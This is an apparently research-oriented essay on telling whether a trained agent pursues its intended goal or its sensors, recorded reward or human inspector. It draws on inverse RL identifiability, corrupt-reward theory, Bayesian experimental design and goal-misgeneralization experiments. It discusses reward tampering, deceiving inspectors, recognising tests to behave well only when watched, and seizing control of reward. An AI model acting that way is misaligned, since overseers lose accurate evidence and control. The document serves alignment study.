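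As long as the environment stays the same, neither kind of change matters much, because all the reward functions in the set rank the agent's possible policies identically. Their rankings diverge when the environment changes. If the agent can choose between a gripper that never drops anything and one that always does, the two reward functions above rank the grippers in opposite orders. An outcome that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the average, so its reward can take any value. "Pursues E" and "pursues S" differ in this way, because they assign different rewards to an empty plate with a photograph in front of the camera, which never occurs in ordinary training.

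Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they are as far apart as possible). They show that if the new environment differs from the old one in even a single state, however slightly, reward functions that fit the old behaviour can be at distance 1 in the new environment. A small change in the discount factor can have the same effect, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

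These are worst-case results about all conceivable reward functions, so they don't show that inference usually fails after a small change. The result about changed environments also requires that the reward can vary with the outcome of an action. This condition fits the apricot problem because a sensor reading is an outcome.

### What several environments add

An observer can narrow down an agent's reward much further by watching the same agent in more than one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a noisy agent whose reward depends on the state and the action. With four states and three actions in each, there are 12 unknown rewards. The agent's action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so watching it in one environment supplies two independent numbers per state, or eight in total. That leaves four unknowns, one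 for each state.

A second environment with different dynamics or a different discount factor adds four unknowns of its own. But the underlying rewards are the same in both, which gives 12 equations for the eight unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward function up to an added constant, provided that they differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions* puts the exception simply: 

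identification fails if shaping the reward one way in one environment, and another way in the other, can produce identical rewards. (The paper's full title is *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022).) Two environments that are nearly alike may pass this test and still be of little use, because small errors in estimating the agent's behaviour then become large errors in the inferred reward.

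In the apricot room, the four states could be the combinations of E and S: an apricot with a click, an apricot without one, an empty plate with a click, and an empty plate without one. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer has seen how the agent acts in every state, but two of these four occur only when the sensor is faulty.

Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. If the experimenter moves the walls and the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, then it values y too, and the distances show roughly how much.

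If the experimenter can arrange any environment, a short procedure recovers the whole reward function except for its scale and zero point. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states until the best and worst are known. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

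Suppose an agent cares about both the apricot and the click, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The best state is an apricot with a click, worth 1, and the worst is an empty plate in silence, worth 0. The agent will choose a silent apricot over a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state and a 50% chance of the worst, but will choose the gamble if the chance of the best state rises to 75%. Each choice halves the remaining range, so seven choices fix the silent apricot's value to within 0.01. The procedure can therefore detect mixed goals, which comparing only "pursues E" and "pursues S" would miss.

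Amin and Singh regard this much control as unrealistic, and also consider an experimenter who can choose only from a limited set of environments. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. Repeated experiments can reduce such errors, but only as far as the available environments allow. If two goals would produce the same behaviour under every sensor fault the designers can introduce, trying all of those faults will not tell the goals apart.

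All these results assume that the observer has listed the states in advance and has a correct model of how the agent turns its goal into behaviour. A goal that concerns something missing from the list is not among the candidates. The model matters because an agent that ignores a photograph may pursue the apricot, or it may pursue the reading and fail to realise that the photograph would help.

Skalse and Abate find that the standard models tolerate little error here. If the aim is to recover the right ranking of all policies, the two noisy models can be wrong only about how noisy the agent is. The model of a perfectly optimal agent tolerates no error. They also describe earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann, who tried to learn an agent's goal and its way of acting together from one stream of behaviour. Even with a preference for simple explanations, this method always admits some degenerate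 solutions.

### When the learner has only corrupt rewards

An agent faces a version of this problem when it tries to learn what its designers want from rewards it can't fully trust. Everitt and colleagues model this by giving each state a true reward and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. The function might leave the reward unchanged in most rooms but turn every reward into 1 in the shower. They score an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the true rewards from the start.

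Their no-free-lunch theorem states that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. For example, in one world an apricot is worth 1, an empty plate is worth 0 and the sensor is accurate. In the mirror world the apricot is worth 0, the empty plate is worth 1 and the sensor reports the opposite of the truth. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both and misses in one whatever true reward it gains in the other.

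Learning can't be expected to work under such conditions, so Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states are corrupt, most states offer a decent reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even with these generous assumptions, they construct cases with ten risky states in which an ordinary reward-maximising agent loses 90% of the available reward per step in the long run. An agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward does no better, because it settles on whichever state looks best and cannot discover that this state is the corrupt one.

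The trouble is that the agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the sensor, the robot never hears about the shower from anywhere else. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while in another. Their smallest example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of the states corrupts what it observes. With a kitchen and a shower, it looks like this:

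| Feedback | Observed in the kitchen | Observed in the shower | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the current room only | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| About both rooms | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both rooms to be corrupt. In general, suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case it takes a majority vote, since at most q votes can be wrong. With one corrupt state, observations from three different states are enough. Once the agent can learn the true rewards, its average regret falls towards zero.

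This is the best formal support for second checks. A careful human evaluation back in the laboratory could count as a safe state. But the majority vote works only if the error depends on where the agent is when it receives the information. A short circuit in the shower plausibly meets that condition, but a convincing fake apricot doesn't, because it would fool three cameras as easily as one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without their assumptions, the agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every source is wrong in the same way.

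An agent can also limit the damage without working out which states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues analyse a "quantilising" agent, which picks at random among the states with high observed reward. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and the generous assumptions hold, its average regret is at most about 0.06. They also tested it on a small grid with four good squares and one corrupt square that looked slightly better. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, earned an average true reward of 0.009, while the best quantilising agent earned 0.765. The quantilising agent's results varied widely, as one would expect when some runs pick the corrupt square and stay there.

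### The regress of second checks

The main objection to the whole approach is that a second check is itself a channel. Suppose that the designers cover the lens with a photograph and send a person to look at the plate, and that the person's verdict determines the recorded reward. The training episodes now look like the first four rows of this table:

| Episode | E | S | Second check | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
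| Apricot, working camera | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty plate, working camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apricot, covered lens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty plate, covered lens | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty plate, covered lens, person deceived | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth row is evidence against S. But the second check has the same values as E in all four rows, so "satisfy the person" fits the training data as well as "put an apricot on the plate" does. The two goals differ only in the last row, where the recorded reward favours the wrong one.

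The same problem remains if the designers add a scale, a second person or a chemical test. Let C₁ to Cₙ be all the channels they use, and let g be the rule that combines them, so that the reward is R = g(C₁, …, Cₙ). By construction, the goal "make g come out at 1" then matches every reward the agent has ever received. An episode could count against this goal only if the designers recorded a reward that differed from g. To do so, they would need to know that g was wrong, and their source for that would be another channel that belongs in g.

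On Arbital, Yudkowsky sets a condition for a fair experiment. Designers might widen the agent's options several times with Q, the signal that marks fake rewards, switched on, and then switch Q off to see whether the agent still avoids fakes. But the agent must at some point become able to interfere with Q. A sufficiently capable agent could put a television screen in front of any sensor, so an experiment that never allows interference leaves out the difficulty it is supposed to study. For the same reason, no part of the agent's sense data may be permanently tied to the apricot. Otherwise, an agent that had merely learned to produce that data would appear to have solved the problem.

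He also requires the agent to keep getting better at producing apricots as its options widen. Otherwise, an agent could succeed trivially if it stopped learning after the first phase, because it would never discover how to tamper.

Yudkowsky's preferred alternative, identifying the apricot as a hidden cause of the sense data, runs into a version of the same regress. Interventions do help identify a hidden cause. Putting an apricot on the plate changes the camera image, the weight on the scale and the person's verdict together, while tampering with the camera changes only the image. A learner could therefore infer that the three readings share a hidden cause. But "an object that looks and weighs like an apricot" would also change all three. To rule it out, the designers would need a convincing fake and a way to tell the learner that it was fake.

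### The magic box

Cohen and Hutter reach a similar conclusion from the agent's side with their magic box, whose number reaches the agent through a camera. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls "reward equals the number on the box" the distal model and "reward equals the number the camera sees" the proximal model. There are other models, such as one in which reward equals the number sent down the wire after software has read the image.

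In Pearl's terms, an agent that puts paper between the box and the camera sets the camera's input directly, and the result refutes the distal model. An agent can block the path from the box to the camera and still receive reward, but it can't receive reward without the last step in the causal chain. Experiments of this kind can therefore refute every model except the one closest to the recorded reward.

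Cohen gives four conditions for expecting an advanced agent to do this:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so sees the value of finding out which hypothesis is right.
- It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
- The experiment costs it little.

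(Two further conditions concern whether such an agent could then take control of its reward against human opposition.)

During the interview, one of the hosts suggests putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count, which is very close to a deliberate sensor fault. Cohen replies that the designers would need some signal to tell the agent this, such as a button meaning "this reward is wrong". The proximal model then becomes "reward equals the number the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button", which is slightly more complicated than before but still fits all the data.

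### How far the objection goes

The regress shows that the training data can't favour the apricot over the checks, but not that an agent will end up pursuing the checks. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the odds between them don't change, so the outcome depends on what the agent or the training process favoured to begin with. Cohen and Hutter recognise this in The Conversation, where they limit the argument to agents without "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world.

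Cohen makes an exception for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning" is much simpler than "reward comes from a computer on Earth that is simulating a chess game", and a program that can only move pieces would struggle to test which is true. He expects this protection to weaken in agents that work in the real world, because they need to understand computers and cameras anyway, so a proximal model like the second one adds little complexity.

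Deliberate faults might restore some of the protection. Cohen suggests that designers could keep complicating the proximal model until the agent gives it little weight, and wants someone to investigate whether this is reasonable. Suppose an agent halves the initial weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. If each kind of fault adds three bits to the camera hypothesis, ten kinds reduce its initial weight by a factor of about a billion, while "an apricot on the plate" stays as simple as before.

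The calculation works only against goals that mention particular channels. The description "whatever number ends up in the log" stays the same length whether training includes one kind of fault or ten. If an agent already has the concept of a recorded reward, adding faults and checks won't make the goal of pursuing it more complex. Faults are therefore likely to discourage the pursuit of S more than the pursuit of R.

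It is also unclear how well a trained neural network can be described as an agent weighing hypotheses. If Turner is right about what reward does, the network may have no theory about where the reward came from. Its inductive biases could favour the apricot or something else, as with the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen responds to Turner's argument with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must work out what each new game rewards by treating something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. Cohen also expects agents to be less capable if they become convinced of one hypothesis when their past data fit two, and he expects better training to weed them out.

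This argument is persuasive for agents that must keep discovering new goals from feedback. It is less so for an agent whose task stays the same, which can do the task well without reasoning about where its reward comes from. Cohen accepts that narrow tasks may not require such reasoning. The argument also leaves open the empirical question of how strongly real training favours one goal over another.

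The objection also assumes that the agent can influence the check. If it can't deceive the person who inspects the plate, the only way to satisfy that person is to provide an apricot, and the two goals lead to the same behaviour. The designers still don't know which goal the agent has, but the difference does no harm until the agent gains other ways to satisfy the inspector. Training methods that keep the agent from influencing its feedback are meant to preserve this situation.

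Diagnostic tests avoid part of the regress. In a test episode, the designers can leave the plate empty themselves, so they don't need a channel to know whether it holds an apricot. They can then make the camera, the scale and the person all report one. These false reports don't affect training, because the episode's reward isn't used in an update.

The agent still needs at least one accurate cue that the plate is empty. If that cue is touch, an agent that keeps working might be pursuing either the apricot or just the feel of one. The designers can expose any goal tied to a single cue by leaving a different cue accurate in each test, but an agent whose goal was to make all its cues agree would still pass.

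The designers could identify that agent by offering it, while all its cues are accurate, a device that will later make every cue indicate an apricot when the plate is empty. An agent that pursues agreement among its cues has a reason to switch the device on, unlike one that pursues the apricot. The test depends on the agent understanding the device and expecting it to keep working. An agent that suspects the designers are watching and will take the device away may leave it off whichever goal it has.

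## Choosing the most informative faults

Designers may think of dozens of sensor faults but have time to try only a few. Some would reveal a lot about the agent's goal, while others would produce the same behaviour whatever the goal was. Designers can use experimental design, a branch of statistics, to estimate in advance how much each fault is likely to reveal.

### Measuring what a test can reveal

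*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews the Bayesian version of the method. The designers first give each goal hypothesis a prior probability, then write down how likely each behaviour would be under each hypothesis. It helps to do this before the test. In *EvoSCM* (2026), an AI agent that experiments on causal models commits to a prediction from every hypothesis before it intervenes, so that it can't rationalise the result afterwards.

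Once the designers have seen the behaviour, they update the prior with Bayes' rule, which for any number of hypotheses reads:

P(goal | behaviour) = P(goal) × P(behaviour | goal) / P(behaviour)

Entropy measures how uncertain they are, in bits:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability of a hypothesis, and the sum covers all of them. Entropy is 0 if one hypothesis is certain, 1 bit if two are equally likely, and 1.585 bits if three are. The value of a test is the amount by which the designers expect it to reduce their uncertainty:

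expected information gain = H before the test − average H after it

The average weights each behaviour the agent might show by its probability. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces this way of comparing experiments to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

### Two faults and three hypotheses

Suppose the designers think a trained agent is equally likely to pursue the apricot, the camera reading or the recorded reward. The second check is a person who looks at the plate, and the log stores a reward of 1 only if that person sees an apricot. Fetching an apricot takes some effort, so an agent with no reason to fetch one does nothing. The agent knows all this, and it can feel what is on the plate. The designers can introduce two faults in test episodes:

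- **Fault A** fools the camera but not the second check. The designers tape a photograph of an apricot over the lens and leave the plate empty.
- **Fault B** fools both. The designers put a wax apricot on the plate, which looks real to the camera and to the person.

| The agent pursues | Under fault A | Under fault B |
|---|---|---|
| The apricot | Fetches an apricot | Fetches an apricot |
| The camera reading | Does nothing | Does nothing |
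| The recorded reward | Fetches an apricot | Does nothing |

Under fault A, there is a one-in-three chance that the agent does nothing. If it does nothing, the designers know that it pursues the camera reading, and their entropy falls to 0. Otherwise the agent fetches an apricot, which leaves two equally likely hypotheses and 1 bit of entropy. The average entropy afterwards is 0.667 bits, so the expected gain is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

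Fault B also yields 0.918 bits, but it separates the apricot from the other two goals. Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern of behaviour across the two faults, so using both yields all 1.585 bits. Using fault A twice would still yield only 0.918 bits.

The designers don't always need both faults. If the agent does nothing under fault A, they already have their answer. Rainforth and colleagues explain that choosing each test based on earlier results usually works better than fixing the whole series in advance. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) illustrates why with tasks meant to reveal how a person plans. The most informative task depended on the person's planning strategy, which the experimenter doesn't know at the start.

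The two faults tie only because the prior is even. If the designers think there is an 80% chance that the agent pursues the apricot and a 10% chance of each alternative, fault A yields 0.469 bits and fault B yields 0.722. The choice also depends on what the designers want to know. If they only want to know whether the agent pursues the apricot, fault B answers that question completely. With the even prior, it yields 0.918 bits about that question, compared with 0.251 for fault A.

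### Allowing for mistakes

Real agents drop things and misunderstand their surroundings, so no hypothesis predicts their choices perfectly. Suppose that the agent makes the choice a hypothesis predicts with probability 0.95 if that hypothesis is true. If the agent fetches an apricot under fault A, the likelihood ratio between "pursues the apricot" and "pursues the camera reading" is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1. Three independent tests with the same result give a combined ratio of 19³, or 6,859 to 1.

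As in ordinary training, repetition doesn't help distinguish hypotheses that make the same prediction. "Pursues the apricot" and "pursues the recorded reward" agree under fault A, so the ratio between them stays at 0.95 / 0.95, or 1 to 1.

Errors also reduce the expected gain, which is easiest to see if we write it in another way:

expected information gain = H of the behaviour − average H of the behaviour once the goal is known

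Under fault A, the agent now fetches an apricot with probability (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.65, which gives an entropy of 0.934 bits. Even if the designers knew the goal, the 5% error rate would leave 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the behaviour. The difference is 0.648 bits, down from 0.918.

The subtraction matters because unpredictable behaviour need not be informative. If the designers put two identical apricots at equal distances from the agent, every hypothesis predicts an even chance of left or right. The behaviour then has an entropy of 1 bit overall, but also 1 bit under each hypothesis, so the expected gain is 0.

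### When the true goal is missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list, even if none of them is true. Suppose the agent's real goal is to have something round and orange on the plate. Under fault A the plate is empty, so the agent fetches an apricot. Under fault B the wax apricot already satisfies the goal, so the agent does nothing. An agent that pursued the recorded reward would behave the same way. After three tests with each fault, the designers would be 99.97% sure of the false hypothesis that the agent pursues the recorded reward.

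Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, found the same problem in simulations. The true reward depended on combinations of features, but one version of their algorithm assumed that each feature added to the total separately. That version had little uncertainty about the reward by the end, yet still performed badly in new environments. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) calls this misspecification, where no candidate on the list can reproduce the truth and the resulting probabilities become unreliable or biased.

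An agent's behaviour can suggest that none of the hypotheses predicts it well. For example, an agent might pursue the apricot but have learned to wait for a repair whenever something covers the lens. It would do nothing under fault A and fetch an apricot under fault B, a pattern that isn't in the table. After three tests with each fault, Bayes' rule would give the apricot and camera-reading hypotheses a probability of about 50% each. This would look like ordinary uncertainty even though the results had only about a 1 in 9,000 chance under either hypothesis.

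*Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes enlarging a wrong model as the natural remedy. The designers could add a catch-all hypothesis that gives every behaviour a probability of one half. Even if they initially give the catch-all a probability of only 1%, the six results from the waiting agent raise it to 69%, a sign that they should look for another explanation.

The catch-all would not help the designers detect the round-and-orange agent, because "pursues the recorded reward" predicts that agent's behaviour far better than chance. Somebody has to think of the round-and-orange goal and find a fault that reveals it. The designers could do this by letting the person touch the wax apricot. The log would then store 0, so an agent that pursued the recorded reward would fetch a real apricot, while the round-and-orange agent would still do nothing.

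*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) offers a more general defence by replacing the ordinary Bayesian update with one that is less sensitive to a wrong model. It reports similar results when the model is right and often better ones when it is wrong. This might make the designers less overconfident, but it would not add the missing goal to their list.

### Algorithms that choose what to ask

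Most algorithms that select their own tests come from research on learning a person's reward.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) builds on Amin and Singh's earlier work. The learner knows only that each state is worth between −1 and 1 to a person, and it can set tasks in which the person either stays in a state or moves to a reference state worth 0. The learner attaches a known bonus or penalty to each state and observes the person's choices. If the person stays in a state despite a penalty of 0.5, it must be worth at least 0.5 to them. As with Amin and Singh's gambles, each answer halves the remaining range. But one demonstration shows what the person would do in every state, so seven demonstrations locate all the rewards to within 0.01, however many states there are.

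Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can't choose its tasks. It proposes a way of acting in each one, and a person gives a demonstration only if the proposal is clearly worse than what they would have done. With d unknown rewards and a tolerance of ε, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. It may still not discover the reward, because if the tasks keep repeating, it stops making mistakes and so stops learning. The same could happen to designers who keep running similar tests.

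In active inverse reward design, the method of Mindermann and colleagues, a designer chooses between reward functions. The inputs are a training environment, a prior over possible true rewards and a model of how accurately the designer answers. At each step, the algorithm selects the small set of candidate reward functions with the highest expected information gain, and the designer says which would produce the best behaviour in that environment.

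Their example is a flight-booking agent. Alice is happy when it books a $7 nonstop daytime flight, but this doesn't show how she feels about overnight flights, since the agent never booked one. The algorithm therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would make the agent book a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it book an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

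Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated people on a task involving flights with 20 features and on a navigation task. Questions chosen by the method substantially outperformed random ones, and the advantage grew over time because random questions rarely address the little uncertainty that remains. Building each question one option at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions. The method couldn't learn the value of a feature that never appeared in the training environment.

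*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) presents an algorithm that chooses environments instead of questions, which is closer to choosing faults. The algorithm takes a set of environments, a prior over rewards and a budget of demonstrations. For each environment, it computes the best policy under the current distribution over rewards and estimates how much that policy would lose compared with the best policy for the true reward. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where the expected loss is largest. Unlike information gain, this rule ignores uncertainty that would not affect behaviour.

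In one test, a person had to reach any of three goal squares in a maze while avoiding lava. A person in a fixed maze always goes to the nearest goal, so more demonstrations there reveal nothing about the other two. By moving the walls, the algorithm located all three goals and most of the lava from two demonstrations in each of three mazes. Randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals.

Results on simulated control tasks were less clear. Kleine Buening and colleagues scored the learned rewards in new environments, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 matches the demonstrator. Rewards learned from chosen environments scored 71 in a continuous maze, compared with 53 for random environments, and 69 compared with 53 with a swimming robot. With two other robots, they scored slightly lower than rewards learned from random environments, but the differences were within the margin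 of error. Varying the environments at random may therefore provide much of the benefit.

### Newer versions

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use expected information gain to choose the environment. Because there are too many possible rewards to list, they sample some from the current beliefs, simulate how a person with each reward would behave, and measure how well the behaviour distinguishes the rewards. In their grid worlds, one long demonstration gave more information than a single action, but less than the same number of actions observed in separately chosen states. If this carries over to sensor faults, many short tests would be better than a few long ones.

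A follow-up, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compares methods based on information gain with one that requests demonstrations wherever the person's actions are hardest to predict. One of its test grids contains a jail that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally good, so the person acts at random. The method based on unpredictability requested demonstrations in the jail every time and learned nothing useful. The methods based on information gain found the best policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

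The follow-up also gives the first guarantee for this kind of method when the demonstrator makes mistakes, but the guarantee is very loose. For a world with 64 states and five actions, and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the upper bound is more than five billion queries. In an experiment on a larger grid, 50 were enough.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger guarantee. Its algorithm first tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to give the most new information. After the first phase, the error on those environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking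 the mazes in turn did with 100. This advantage disappeared when all the environments revealed the same things about the reward. The algorithm also can't learn anything about the reward that none of the environments reveals.

Their algorithm often picked mazes in which the person could not reach any goal. A person who wanders at random in such a maze reveals that none of the reachable squares is better than another, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed unsolvable mazes as uninformative. The apricot agent's designers could similarly remove all the apricots. An agent that pursues the apricot then has nothing useful to do, while one that pursues the camera reading can still hold up a photograph.

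### When the subject is a trained agent

These algorithms mostly infer a human's reward, though the experiments use simulated demonstrators. They are designed to need few demonstrations because a person's time is limited. But designers can run a trained agent thousands of times from the same starting point, so the harder task is to find faults for which the hypotheses predict different behavior.

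Some methods also stop working when the learner is studying a trained agent instead of a person. Amin and colleagues assume that the person cares about the bonuses and penalties the learner adds, but a trained agent may not care about a bonus in the log unless it already pursues recorded reward. The designers would then have to change the agent's surroundings instead, which Amin and colleagues say a slightly more complicated version of their method does.

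In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing the models' outputs with those from before the training. Uncertainty about the reward fell over five rounds of data. A model trained on the reward inferred after the first round learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds worked about as well as the original classifier.

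Bou and colleagues split their data into equal rounds and did not choose the data for each round by how informative they expected it to be. They also never made the classifier faulty, so their results can't distinguish the goal "avoid toxic text" from "satisfy the classifier".

*Betting against the simulator* (2026) chooses its tests to identify a model rather than its goal. An auditor sends prompts to an online service to check whether the service is running the advertised language model or a cheaper substitute. Choosing prompts adaptively took up to 61% fewer queries than choosing them at random. The auditor learned to more often ask the model to name a colour, because the substitutes' answers to that prompt differed most from the advertised model's. Nobody appears to have used this approach to choose sensor faults for a trained agent.

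A trained agent may also recognise the test and behave as the designers hope. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues on this concern, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent pursuing the camera reading always recognises fault A and fetches an apricot to look good. If the agent fetches one, the ratio in favour of "pursues the apricot" is only 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9 to 1. Three such results no longer give 6,859 to 1, because the tests are not independent. An agent that recognises the fault once will recognise it every time, so the ratio stays below 2 to 1 however often the designers repeat the test.

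If the agent did nothing, that would still favour "pursues the camera reading" by 10 to 1. But the designers would expect to see this less often, and the expected gain from fault A falls from 0.648 bits to 0.198. They may therefore learn more from a fault that the agent is unlikely to recognise, even if that fault would separate the hypotheses less sharply when the agent suspects nothing.

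## Ordering the training: when to break the link between goal and sensor

Unlike a fault in a test episode, a fault in training changes the agent, so the designers have to decide when faults should begin, how often they should occur, and when they can stop correcting the reward.

### Widening the agent's options in stages

Yudkowsky's proposal on Arbital for teaching an agent not to tamper is largely about this order. The designers keep widening the agent's options, first with Q, the signal that marks fake rewards, and then without it. In the apricot room, the training might run like this:

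1. The agent's arm can reach only the bowl and the plate, so the only way to get reward is to fetch an apricot.
2. The designers put a photograph of an apricot within reach. Showing it to the camera is easier than fetching the fruit, but Q marks the resulting reward as fake.
3. They add wax apricots, then access to the button. Q marks the rewards from these too.
4. They switch Q off and let the arm reach the wire between the button and the computer. Touching the wire produces reward, and nothing marks it as fake.

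If the proposal works, the agent ignores the wire because it has learned a general lesson from the earlier stages, such as "don't interfere with the reward" or "pursue the apricot that the reward stands for". If the agent has learned only to avoid photographs, wax and the button, it touches the wire.

Yudkowsky says that the algorithm changes when Q goes off, but does not specify how Q should enter the update. The simplest option is to record a reward of 0 whenever Q marks a fake. Some change is needed because ordinary training would strengthen touching the wire as soon as the agent tried it.

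His conditions against trivial solutions apply at every stage. The agent must keep getting better at producing apricots, for instance by using its longer arm to reach more fruit. Every reading, including Q, must also be open to interference at some point.

Yudkowsky thought researchers were closer to being able to try this proposal than his alternative, which was to point the agent at a hidden cause. But he called it "an ad-hoc approach to a deep problem" because he worried that the agent would learn to avoid only its own interference. He wrote that, in the most optimistic case, the agent would learn to identify causes because that is how it solves the tampering problem.

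### The coin at the end of the level

No published experiment tests the whole proposal. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that break a different link. The best known is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, which used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns reward.

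The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in 0% to 20% of the training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and doing so in more levels helped further.

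An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the raw success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the basic experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but an agent that chose at random among three ways of moving right did only 3.63 percentage points worse. Even that small lead may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

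The agent might have learned to run right, or it might have learned to head for the wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

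How far the coin has to move is a separate question from how often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere. Results were less encouraging when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region where it could appear. The agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

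### Why average reward neglects rare levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, explains why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough, and tests a training method designed to find them. In one of their mazes, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

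The method relies on regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy for the same level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ, with later rewards discounted, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose for simplicity that the best possible score in every level is 1 and a mouse that goes to the corner scores 0 whenever the cheese is elsewhere.

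| | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in training, with the cheese moved in 1% of levels | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Average score in use, with the cheese moved in 95% of levels | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Largest regret in any level | 0 | 1 |

Training rarely finds the exact best policy. If it stops within 0.01 of the best average score, it may stop at the policy that sends the mouse to the corner. More generally, the first theorem shows that if training gets within ε of the best average score, and distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of training, then a policy that fully pursues the proxy can count as a success. The theorem does not establish that training will produce this policy, since that depends on inductive bias.

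Minimax regret training minimises the largest regret instead. An adversary picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the agent trains on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary supplies levels with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse stops ignoring it.

By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average score on every mixture of levels, however much the mixture differs from training. A perfect policy that can see which level it is in has zero regret on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on every level, so its average regret on any mixture is also at most ε.

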